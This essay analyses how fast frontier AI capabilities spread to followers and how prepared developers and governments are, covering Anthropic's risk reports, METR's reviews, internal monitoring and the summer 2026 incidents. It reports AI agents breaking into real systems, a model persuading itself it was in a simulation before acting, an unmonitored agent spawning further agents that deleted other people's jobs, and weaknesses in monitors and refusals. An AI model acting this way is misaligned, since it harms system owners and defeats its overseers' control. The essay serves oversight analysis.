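The individual results in the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, range from an annual fall of about 2-fold at one capability level to about 30,000-fold at another. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. He also suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. A new calculation without them gave 44-fold and 16-fold, and Shah withdrew his objection about the two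 models.

He still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold was too low. His own forecast for one capability level was about a 13-fold fall over the following year. Overall, MIRI expects about a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the two sides' forecasts are closer than their argument suggests.

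These rates allow a rough calculation of how long a follower must wait. If it has a tenth of the computing power that the leader used, it can reach the same capability once the requirement has fallen tenfold:

months of waiting = 12 × log(10) ÷ log(annual fall)

| Annual fall in the computing power needed | Wait for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (earlier pre-training estimate) | 25 months |
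| 16-fold (MIRI's median) | 10 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI's overall expectation) | 9 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 7 months |

If the follower's own computing power also triples each year, the wait falls from 9 months to about 7. That is near the upper end of the measured lags, which mildly supports the method. However, the tenfold difference in spending between companies may not hold for any one training run.

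By the same calculation, a group with a thousandth of the leader's computing power would wait a little over two years to reach the same capability if the computing power needed falls 20-fold a year, and more than six years if it falls threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that soon after models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough computing power to train such models themselves. But this assumes the trend holds for models much smaller than those researchers have seen keep up with the frontier, and the rate is extremely uncertain.

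### Staff, publications and the knowledge that something works

Followers also learn from the leader's research. Employees change companies and talk to friends elsewhere, and outsiders reconstruct methods from papers and product announcements. Sometimes the most useful information is just that an approach works, because a company can then pursue it without fearing a dead end.

Epoch AI gives two examples of capabilities spreading quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

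Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a follower that understood the leader's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy what the leader had learned.

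People and ideas also move to the leading developers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for cost of living, so the companies with the most computing power can hire people who know what other developers are doing. Publications help both the leaders and the developers behind them.

### Distillation and the evidence for it

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it requires access to those answers but no break-in. It can work very well on particular skills. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a competition mathematics test, and a 32-billion-parameter model from another company scored 72.6% after training on R1's outputs. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%, so there are limits to how much a small model can learn this way.

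Epoch AI weakly concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold. It doubts that distillation explains the whole tenfold difference. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to train its model by trial and error, which takes more computing power.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier in the year.

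Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from its interactions with Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. But Anthropic identified the campaigns itself, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its figures. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much the resulting models improved.

Government statements have added accusations but little evidence. In July, Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop reported that he did not say how the government had learned this. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

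The closest thing to an independent check on whether Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers is indirect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. Anyone collecting Claude's answers would therefore get plenty of ordinary programming and very few attacks. A model trained on them would be strong at coding and weak at exploits, as Kimi K3 is.

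This is a reasonable guess, but the test results also fit other explanations. Moonshot may have cared more about programming customers than about exploits, or the hardest attacks may require more computing power. Kratsios has also alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the American export-control agency is formally investigating whether firms like Moonshot use advanced American chips. If Moonshot did have them, its own training could account for some of the strength that Kratsios attributes to copying.

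If The Decoder is right, blocking dangerous requests stops today's criminals and also keeps the dangerous answers out of a competitor's training data, which gives defenders more time before an open-weight model has the same skill. Developers would then have a good reason to block such requests even when they expect competitors to reach the capability eventually.

### Theft

Theft can cut the lag to almost nothing. Someone who copies a model's weights immediately has the whole model, including abilities the owner refuses to sell, and can remove its safeguards. A thief who takes only research secrets still has to train a model, but can apply the secrets to later models too.

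RAND's five security levels rank a developer's protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers. Level 3 should stop organized criminal groups and employees who steal. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations.

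Google recommends only level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, so a laboratory could follow that recommendation and still lose the model to a foreign intelligence service. Such a service would have good reason to steal it, and a government with large data centres could put the model to use much faster than a criminal group could.

There is little public evidence about theft. In 2024, according to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. One indictment can't show how often this happens, because successful spies have no reason to disclose their thefts. A theft would show up in the measured lags only if the thief released a suspiciously good model, and an intelligence service might use what it stole without releasing anything.

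### Open-weight release

A competitor that catches up can sell access and monitor its customers, as the leader does, so catching up does not automatically give criminals the capability. If the competitor publishes the weights instead, it permanently loses control over who uses the model and how.

AISI's testers got past the open-weight models' refusals without retraining them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests.

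The public lag therefore depends heavily on a few companies' business decisions. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba has leaned toward closed releases, Meta has wavered, and Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the best open-weight developers stopped publishing, the public lag could lengthen abruptly even if their own models stayed as close to the frontier as before. A new entrant, or an existing company that changed its strategy, could shorten it just as abruptly.

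### Does faster research lengthen the lag?

When AI speeds up the leader's research, the effect on the lag depends on how much its followers speed up too. In the timetable from the last section, the four-month lag grew to ten months when only the leader doubled its pace, and shrank to two months when everyone did.

If the leader doubles its pace and reaches a capability at month 6 instead of month 12, followers would have to arrive at month 10 instead of month 16 to keep the lag at four months. They would need to move at 1.6 times their old pace. For a capability that would have taken the leader 24 months at its old pace, they would need 1.75 times. Followers therefore need most of the leader's speedup to avoid falling further behind, and the share they need grows the further away the capability is.

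The leader will probably gain more because it has more computing power, which lets it run more AI researchers and more of their experiments. Epoch AI expects this advantage to become important within a few years and to widen the gap between companies even if their relative computing power stays the same.

The leader can also withhold its best models, which would keep competitors from collecting their answers. Anthropic already does much of its research with models that no outsider can use. According to Axios, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, as companies get better at detecting and preventing distillation. Withholding models and preventing distillation would both hurt a follower that depends on copying much more than one that can do its own research.

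But followers can also start automating research without the leader's newest model, by using public models or their own for coding and experiments. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's products so successful. A small laboratory could use such a model to reproduce published methods faster, even without collecting any answers from Claude.

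Even if a developer withholds a model, staff can still leave, spies can steal the weights, and competitors can learn from an announcement that a result is possible. If AI helps a follower work out how the leader achieved that result, the follower might need less information than it took to copy o1.

The data so far do not settle which effect is stronger. If followers had started four months behind in October 2025 and gained no speed from AI, while the leader ran at 1.9 times its old pace (METR's estimate for Anthropic), they would have been nearly eight months behind a year later. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities is not much lower, at six to seven months. But AISI had already measured a gap of six to ten months for models released earlier in 2025, so it is hard to treat Epoch's estimate as evidence that the gap has widened. The methods also differ, and METR's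 figure is based on one company's benchmark scores.

Withheld models make the trend even harder to see. All these comparisons start from the date a model became available to test. If the leader had already used it privately for three months, a measured lag of four months would mean the capability had actually taken seven months to spread. Defenders benefit from the extra three months only if the leader tells them about the model or gives them early access.

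## How prepared are the developers themselves?

When a company uses a model only internally, its own staff have to secure it, monitor it and judge how dangerous it is, usually with little outside help. The fullest public record of this work comes from Anthropic, which has published Risk Reports under its safety framework since February 2026 and expects to issue one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models, even those it runs only internally, and rates several kinds of catastrophic risk, including the risk from automated research and development, which an acceleration threshold is meant to flag.

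A developer can support a low rating by showing either that its models are too weak to cause the harm or that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if the models were strong enough. Only evidence that the safeguards would work is evidence of readiness.

### February 2026: a model too weak to worry about

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February based its argument almost entirely on the limits of the company's models. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was nowhere near able to automate all the work of AI research. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as robotics and energy. Its precautions against this risk were to keep testing how well its models did research and whether they had dangerous goals. It hoped to strengthen these precautions substantially as the models improved.

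| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public software-engineering test | Solved about 21 on average |
| Internal tasks in improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum score on most tasks |
| Internal tasks modelled on Anthropic's own research | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out parity with an entry-level researcher |
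| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, by Anthropic's count |
| Trend in capabilities | Fairly steady exponential progress over about a year, an estimate in which Anthropic had low confidence |

The two internal tests could no longer show that the model was too weak, because it had passed nearly every task on one and exceeded the cut-off on the other. The argument therefore rested mostly on the survey.

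Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. They thought it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the company needed to set priorities. But they also estimated that using it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

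In February, Anthropic formally rated this risk "very low" in both the summary and the overall assessment of automated research, though it used "low" more loosely elsewhere in the same document. Accounts differ on which rating it gave, and a later correction probably added to the confusion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in August Anthropic corrected its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

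### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had relied on that evidence alone.

The survey was the main problem. Its most sceptical option was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

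Five of the sixteen had chosen a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, a company that questions only the people who gave worrying answers will mostly find mistakes in one direction.

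Staff could also see from the title and first line that the survey would help decide whether the model needed Anthropic's next level of safeguards. METR had found in its randomized trials that developers are poor judges of how AI affects their work, so it would have been wary of even a better survey.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people still chose the direction, research might move several times faster. Anthropic's own threshold allows for this, since a doubling of the pace is enough to meet it.

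Evidence from outside the Risk Report persuaded METR. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Such a record of public use is good evidence, but it doesn't exist for a model that never leaves the company.

METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review, but it didn't do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to allow developers only to remove sensitive details.

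### August 2026: Model 2

By the summer Anthropic had a model of this kind. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time, and an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Staff nonetheless used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. According to The Next Web, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

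Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide error bars. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi estimates that this is about a month's progress. The gain was much larger on CoBench, Anthropic's new test of research ability, in which the model has to find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's own researchers had run into and solved.

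| Model | Share of past research problems diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a model that could fully replace its research staff | 85% |

Anthropic concluded that Model 2 could not replace its researchers. This is probably right, but the gap between 62.8% and 85% is hard to interpret. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so Model 2 could probably diagnose more than 62.8% of the problems that come up in an ordinary week. But the test includes only problems that somebody had already thought worth solving. Deciding what to work on is a large part of research, and a model could reach 85% without being good at it.

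The scores also look noisy. Mythos Preview did better than the later Mythos 5, even though the test leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview is best at. A straight line from Mythos Preview in April to Model 2 in July would reach 85% around March 2027, but it has to skip the model in between, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

Staff opinion had also shifted. In February, Anthropic had reported that none of its respondents expected AI to fully replace junior employees within several months. According to thezvi, a substantial number of engineers now thought it might.

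Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Progress in its Opus models was still on the old trend line. The Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic didn't believe that AI assistance had caused the jump. It also looked for acceleration in other fields and found little. For example, one person working in robotics estimated a 10% speedup there.

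Anthropic described a doubling of the pace as an early warning. It worries most about a runaway process that multiplies effective scale by between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. If effective scale grows 9-fold in an ordinary year, as in Anthropic's example, that is three to ten and a half years of progress in one year. A doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth, well below even the 1,000-fold lower bound. A developer that crosses the threshold should therefore still have some time to act, though how much depends on how quickly the pace rises from two years' progress per year to three.

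The August rating for automated research was "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it than in February's. Axios quotes the reason: Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A company in that position may be safe, but it can no longer rely on its best way of checking.

### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

METR returned to the question in November with far more access, including a private version of the August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

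Estimates of the speedup had been rising all autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists them in order. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document published with a new model) gave a figure of at least 1.5 times the old pace. The card for a smaller Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR then gave 1.9. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

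Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If so, the pace without AI would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is therefore about 1.6 times the pace without AI. On these figures, Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling against either baseline, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include a doubling against both.

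This may be why Anthropic's November filing relied on what the company expected to happen next. Zinner compares the filing with two earlier documents. In an earlier version of its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the filing, made a day later, is compatible with the system card, which concerns a single model and not the direction of the company's research.

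The August Risk Report and that filing were only 88 days apart. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before the evidence required it. But in August it was relying on tests that no longer worked, and the outside reviewers who later saw its private data were unsure that its answer had been right even then.

People without that access had little chance of noticing. As thezvi points out, the scores of Anthropic's public models can be read as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the underlying pace. The trend steepens only when the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express lists three of these. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The August Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July, so two further generations of research assistant arrived before the next report was due. Staff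 using the best of the new models estimated twice the productivity gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He argued that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. That is a fair argument for hiding the methods from rivals, but the redactions also leave governments and defenders unable to check how much time they have.

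### The promised safeguards

Besides its plans for security research, logging and alignment assessments, Anthropic aimed to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. It planned to reach this goal by the time it met the threshold.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this fourth goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company built an automated system for attacking its safeguards and compared the results with those of bug bounties run between April and September. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching this research goal, so completing it is a real achievement. However, the comparison covered the filters that block help with biological weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic can control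 a model that does AI research.

Security looked weaker in August. According to thezvi, Anthropic was still protecting its model weights at a level not designed to stop national governments. The restricted computing clusters it has since set up should help.

Anthropic has published most about its monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions by research and engineering agents, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks the records afterwards and passes about 50 serious cases a week to human reviewers.

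A small team can manage fifty cases a week, but whether that is enough depends on what the automated filters discard before a person looks. By thezvi's account, the second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the genuine problems. A METR employee who probed the system for weaknesses found several new ones. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, but the known weaknesses make this finding less reassuring.

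Some agents had no monitor. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee whose AI use was exempt from monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started more unmonitored agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. At the time, Anthropic was still extending its monitoring to all employees and all such clusters.

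Anthropic's monitoring also relies on models writing out their reasoning honestly. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it does. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning out of the grading, but it found some had leaked in. It estimated that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks.

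The most striking lapse involved safeguards against biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the filters meant to block dangerous biology were not running from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and, after setting aside its own staff's work and deliberate testing, was left with 62 to explain. Employees read all 62 and found no clear misuse.

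No harm seems to have followed, and Anthropic published the failure though it was not required to. But the first Risk Report came out while the filters were still off, and it did not consider these platforms. A safety rating covers only the systems its assessors think to examine. Anthropic wrote that it now thinks other failures of this kind are more likely to exist unnoticed.

Business Today also reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, and some safety research needs people more than chips. The figure is still useful because a company whose research doubles in speed has to decide whether its safety work will get the same help.

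### When models under test reached real systems

The incidents of summer 2026 tested developers' readiness under less favorable conditions. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

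Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability, and had mistakenly been left connected to the internet in an outside company's test environment. Anadolu Agency reported that the cases affected three organizations, and that malicious software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

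The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, points out that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents unprompted. It also quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's reasoning, in which the model recognized that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

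A third organization, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's three cases but not this one, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

These evaluations were run with the safeguards switched off, so they don't show that ordinary customers' models would behave the same way. They are more relevant to automated research, where agents also work for long periods with powerful tools and few people watching. The three-month delay is the most worrying part, because if rivals are about four months behind, a developer that takes three months to notice what its model has done has used up most of its lead before it can warn anyone.

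Anthropic responded by raising its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but changed the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Anthropic had also asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and code, to review that part of the draft. Anthropic published the review, which disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about the new rating. The review also criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. An AI review of AI safety is weak assurance by itself, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic and can demand outside scrutiny of the Risk Reports, had not asked for an outside review.

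### How the other developers compare

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The company's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

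It is hard to say whether this puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic or behind it, because OpenAI describes how hard a task its system can do, while Anthropic describes how much of its work AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts research work into levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude could do most of the task from a brief instruction, under human oversight, for 26% of the work measured, up from below 1% in February. A company could hand over a quarter of its work because that quarter is easy, or have an excellent AI research intern and rarely use it.

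Anthropic wants other laboratories to regularly publish figures like its own. It concedes that no standard method exists, and that using AI to rate the work of AI is risky. Until there is a standard method, outsiders have no common scale for comparing how close two developers are to their thresholds, let alone how well each has prepared.

Outside scrutiny is just as uneven. METR's eleven-week investigation covered only Anthropic, and The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. This makes Anthropic look worse than competitors that may have made the same mistakes without disclosing them. If readers punish a company for disclosing its failures, other companies will have even less reason to look for their own.

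Developers can also show readiness by delaying or withholding a release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic kept Model 2 inside the company, though it was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model limits misuse by customers, but it does not limit the acceleration of AI research if the company's own researchers keep using the model.

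At the other end of the range, thezvi recalls Elon Musk's remark that his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Engineers who build models should think about safety, but somebody also has to run the tests, read the flagged transcripts and tell the chief executive when a model isn't ready. These tasks are difficult for people whose main job is to finish the model.

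Even a developer with such a department can change its own thresholds, as Anthropic did with two of them between the two Risk Reports. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to be a model that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. It is now a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and Anthropic judges that its models may give significant help without meeting it. The change to the threshold for automated research was more of a clarification. thezvi thinks companies now treat their thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects them to act if a model is plainly dangerous, whatever the wording, and to find a way around the wording if crossing a threshold seems harmless.

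That flexibility may produce sensible decisions while the people in charge are careful, but it also means that no outsider can predict what a developer will do at its threshold. And thezvi objects that even if Anthropic completed all four of its planned measures, they would do nothing about the concentration of power or the speed of technological change.

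## How prepared are governments and defenders?

Concentrated power and rapid technological change are problems for governments, but a government can't respond to a research speedup until it knows one is happening. METR needed eleven weeks and a lot of private data to estimate the speedup at one company that had agreed to cooperate. A regulator would need similar access, staff who could interpret what they found, and legal power to act on it.

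Few governments have tried to acquire these. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

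Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that they can use to show they comply. The Code includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying large-scale risks.

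The Act is weakest on internal deployment because it applies to models that a developer places on the market. Under recital 97, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that helps build next year's product is "essential" to it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but Anthropic could reasonably argue that most of the duties never applied to its unreleased Model 2.

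Enforcement of the EU AI Act has so far consisted of formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of them. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for advanced models, can evaluate a model itself.

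On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which models under test had attacked real systems. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its first one. Virkkunen said a formal investigation was a possible next step.

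The AI Office is at least paying attention to automated research. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on 16 November about AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research and development. The newsletter also summarizes an open letter in which three European organizations object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

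Checking how much computing power a company uses would be particularly useful for judging a speedup, because a regulator with reliable figures could work out how much of the company's progress came from better algorithms. The regulator would still need to find out whether AI or a larger research staff had produced those algorithms.

### The United States and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

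Even so, the state sees only the company's own assessment. Three months is also a long time at the current pace, since Anthropic declared its threshold met only 88 days after reporting that it was unmet. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law does not let the state order a developer to slow its research. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require faster incident reports, within 72 hours. Virkkunen told reporters that several American states were already investigating AI incidents.

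President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor with the access METR had could detect a speedup in AI research, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

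The federal government can nevertheless act quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. The directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

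This power applies to what happens inside a company, which the EU's market-based rules mostly do not cover. A government could use it against a model that was accelerating research, since many of the researchers are foreign nationals. But it is a poor substitute for a threshold, because nobody outside the government knew what would trigger the order, so no developer could have prepared for it. The order also cut off defenders who used Mythos 5, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

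The government experts who know these models best work at the British and American AI institutes, which cannot require developers to hand over models, so a developer can decide which models to share and when. Britain's institute, AISI, has had excellent access by agreement. The Next Web reported in September that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra before release with the company's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate AI companies.

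Staffing is a problem as well. In 2025 AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. That is a lot for a government research team, but little compared with the tens of thousands of AI agents that Anthropic runs at once. Another limitation is that the institutes' best-known work measures what a finished model can do, such as complete a simulated attack. To measure how fast a company is moving from one model to the next, the institutes would need the company's scores for unreleased models and its records of staff and computing power.

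China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. They exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a Chinese laboratory's private research model falls outside them. Chinese developers that sell in Europe have to answer to the Commission, and Arab48 reports that the Commission sent questions to Chinese companies, among others.

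The United States and China have started official talks about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The American think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University have run unofficial talks since October 2019, and participants have written about whether the two countries could cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals. An incident channel could limit the damage from a runaway agent. It is less suited to a speedup in AI research, which could happen without any single incident and which each government might prefer to keep secret.

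### The adaptation buffer

People who defend computer networks or run hospitals don't need to know how fast a laboratory's research is moving if they learn early enough what its models can do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time they have to prepare, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers can't yet do it.

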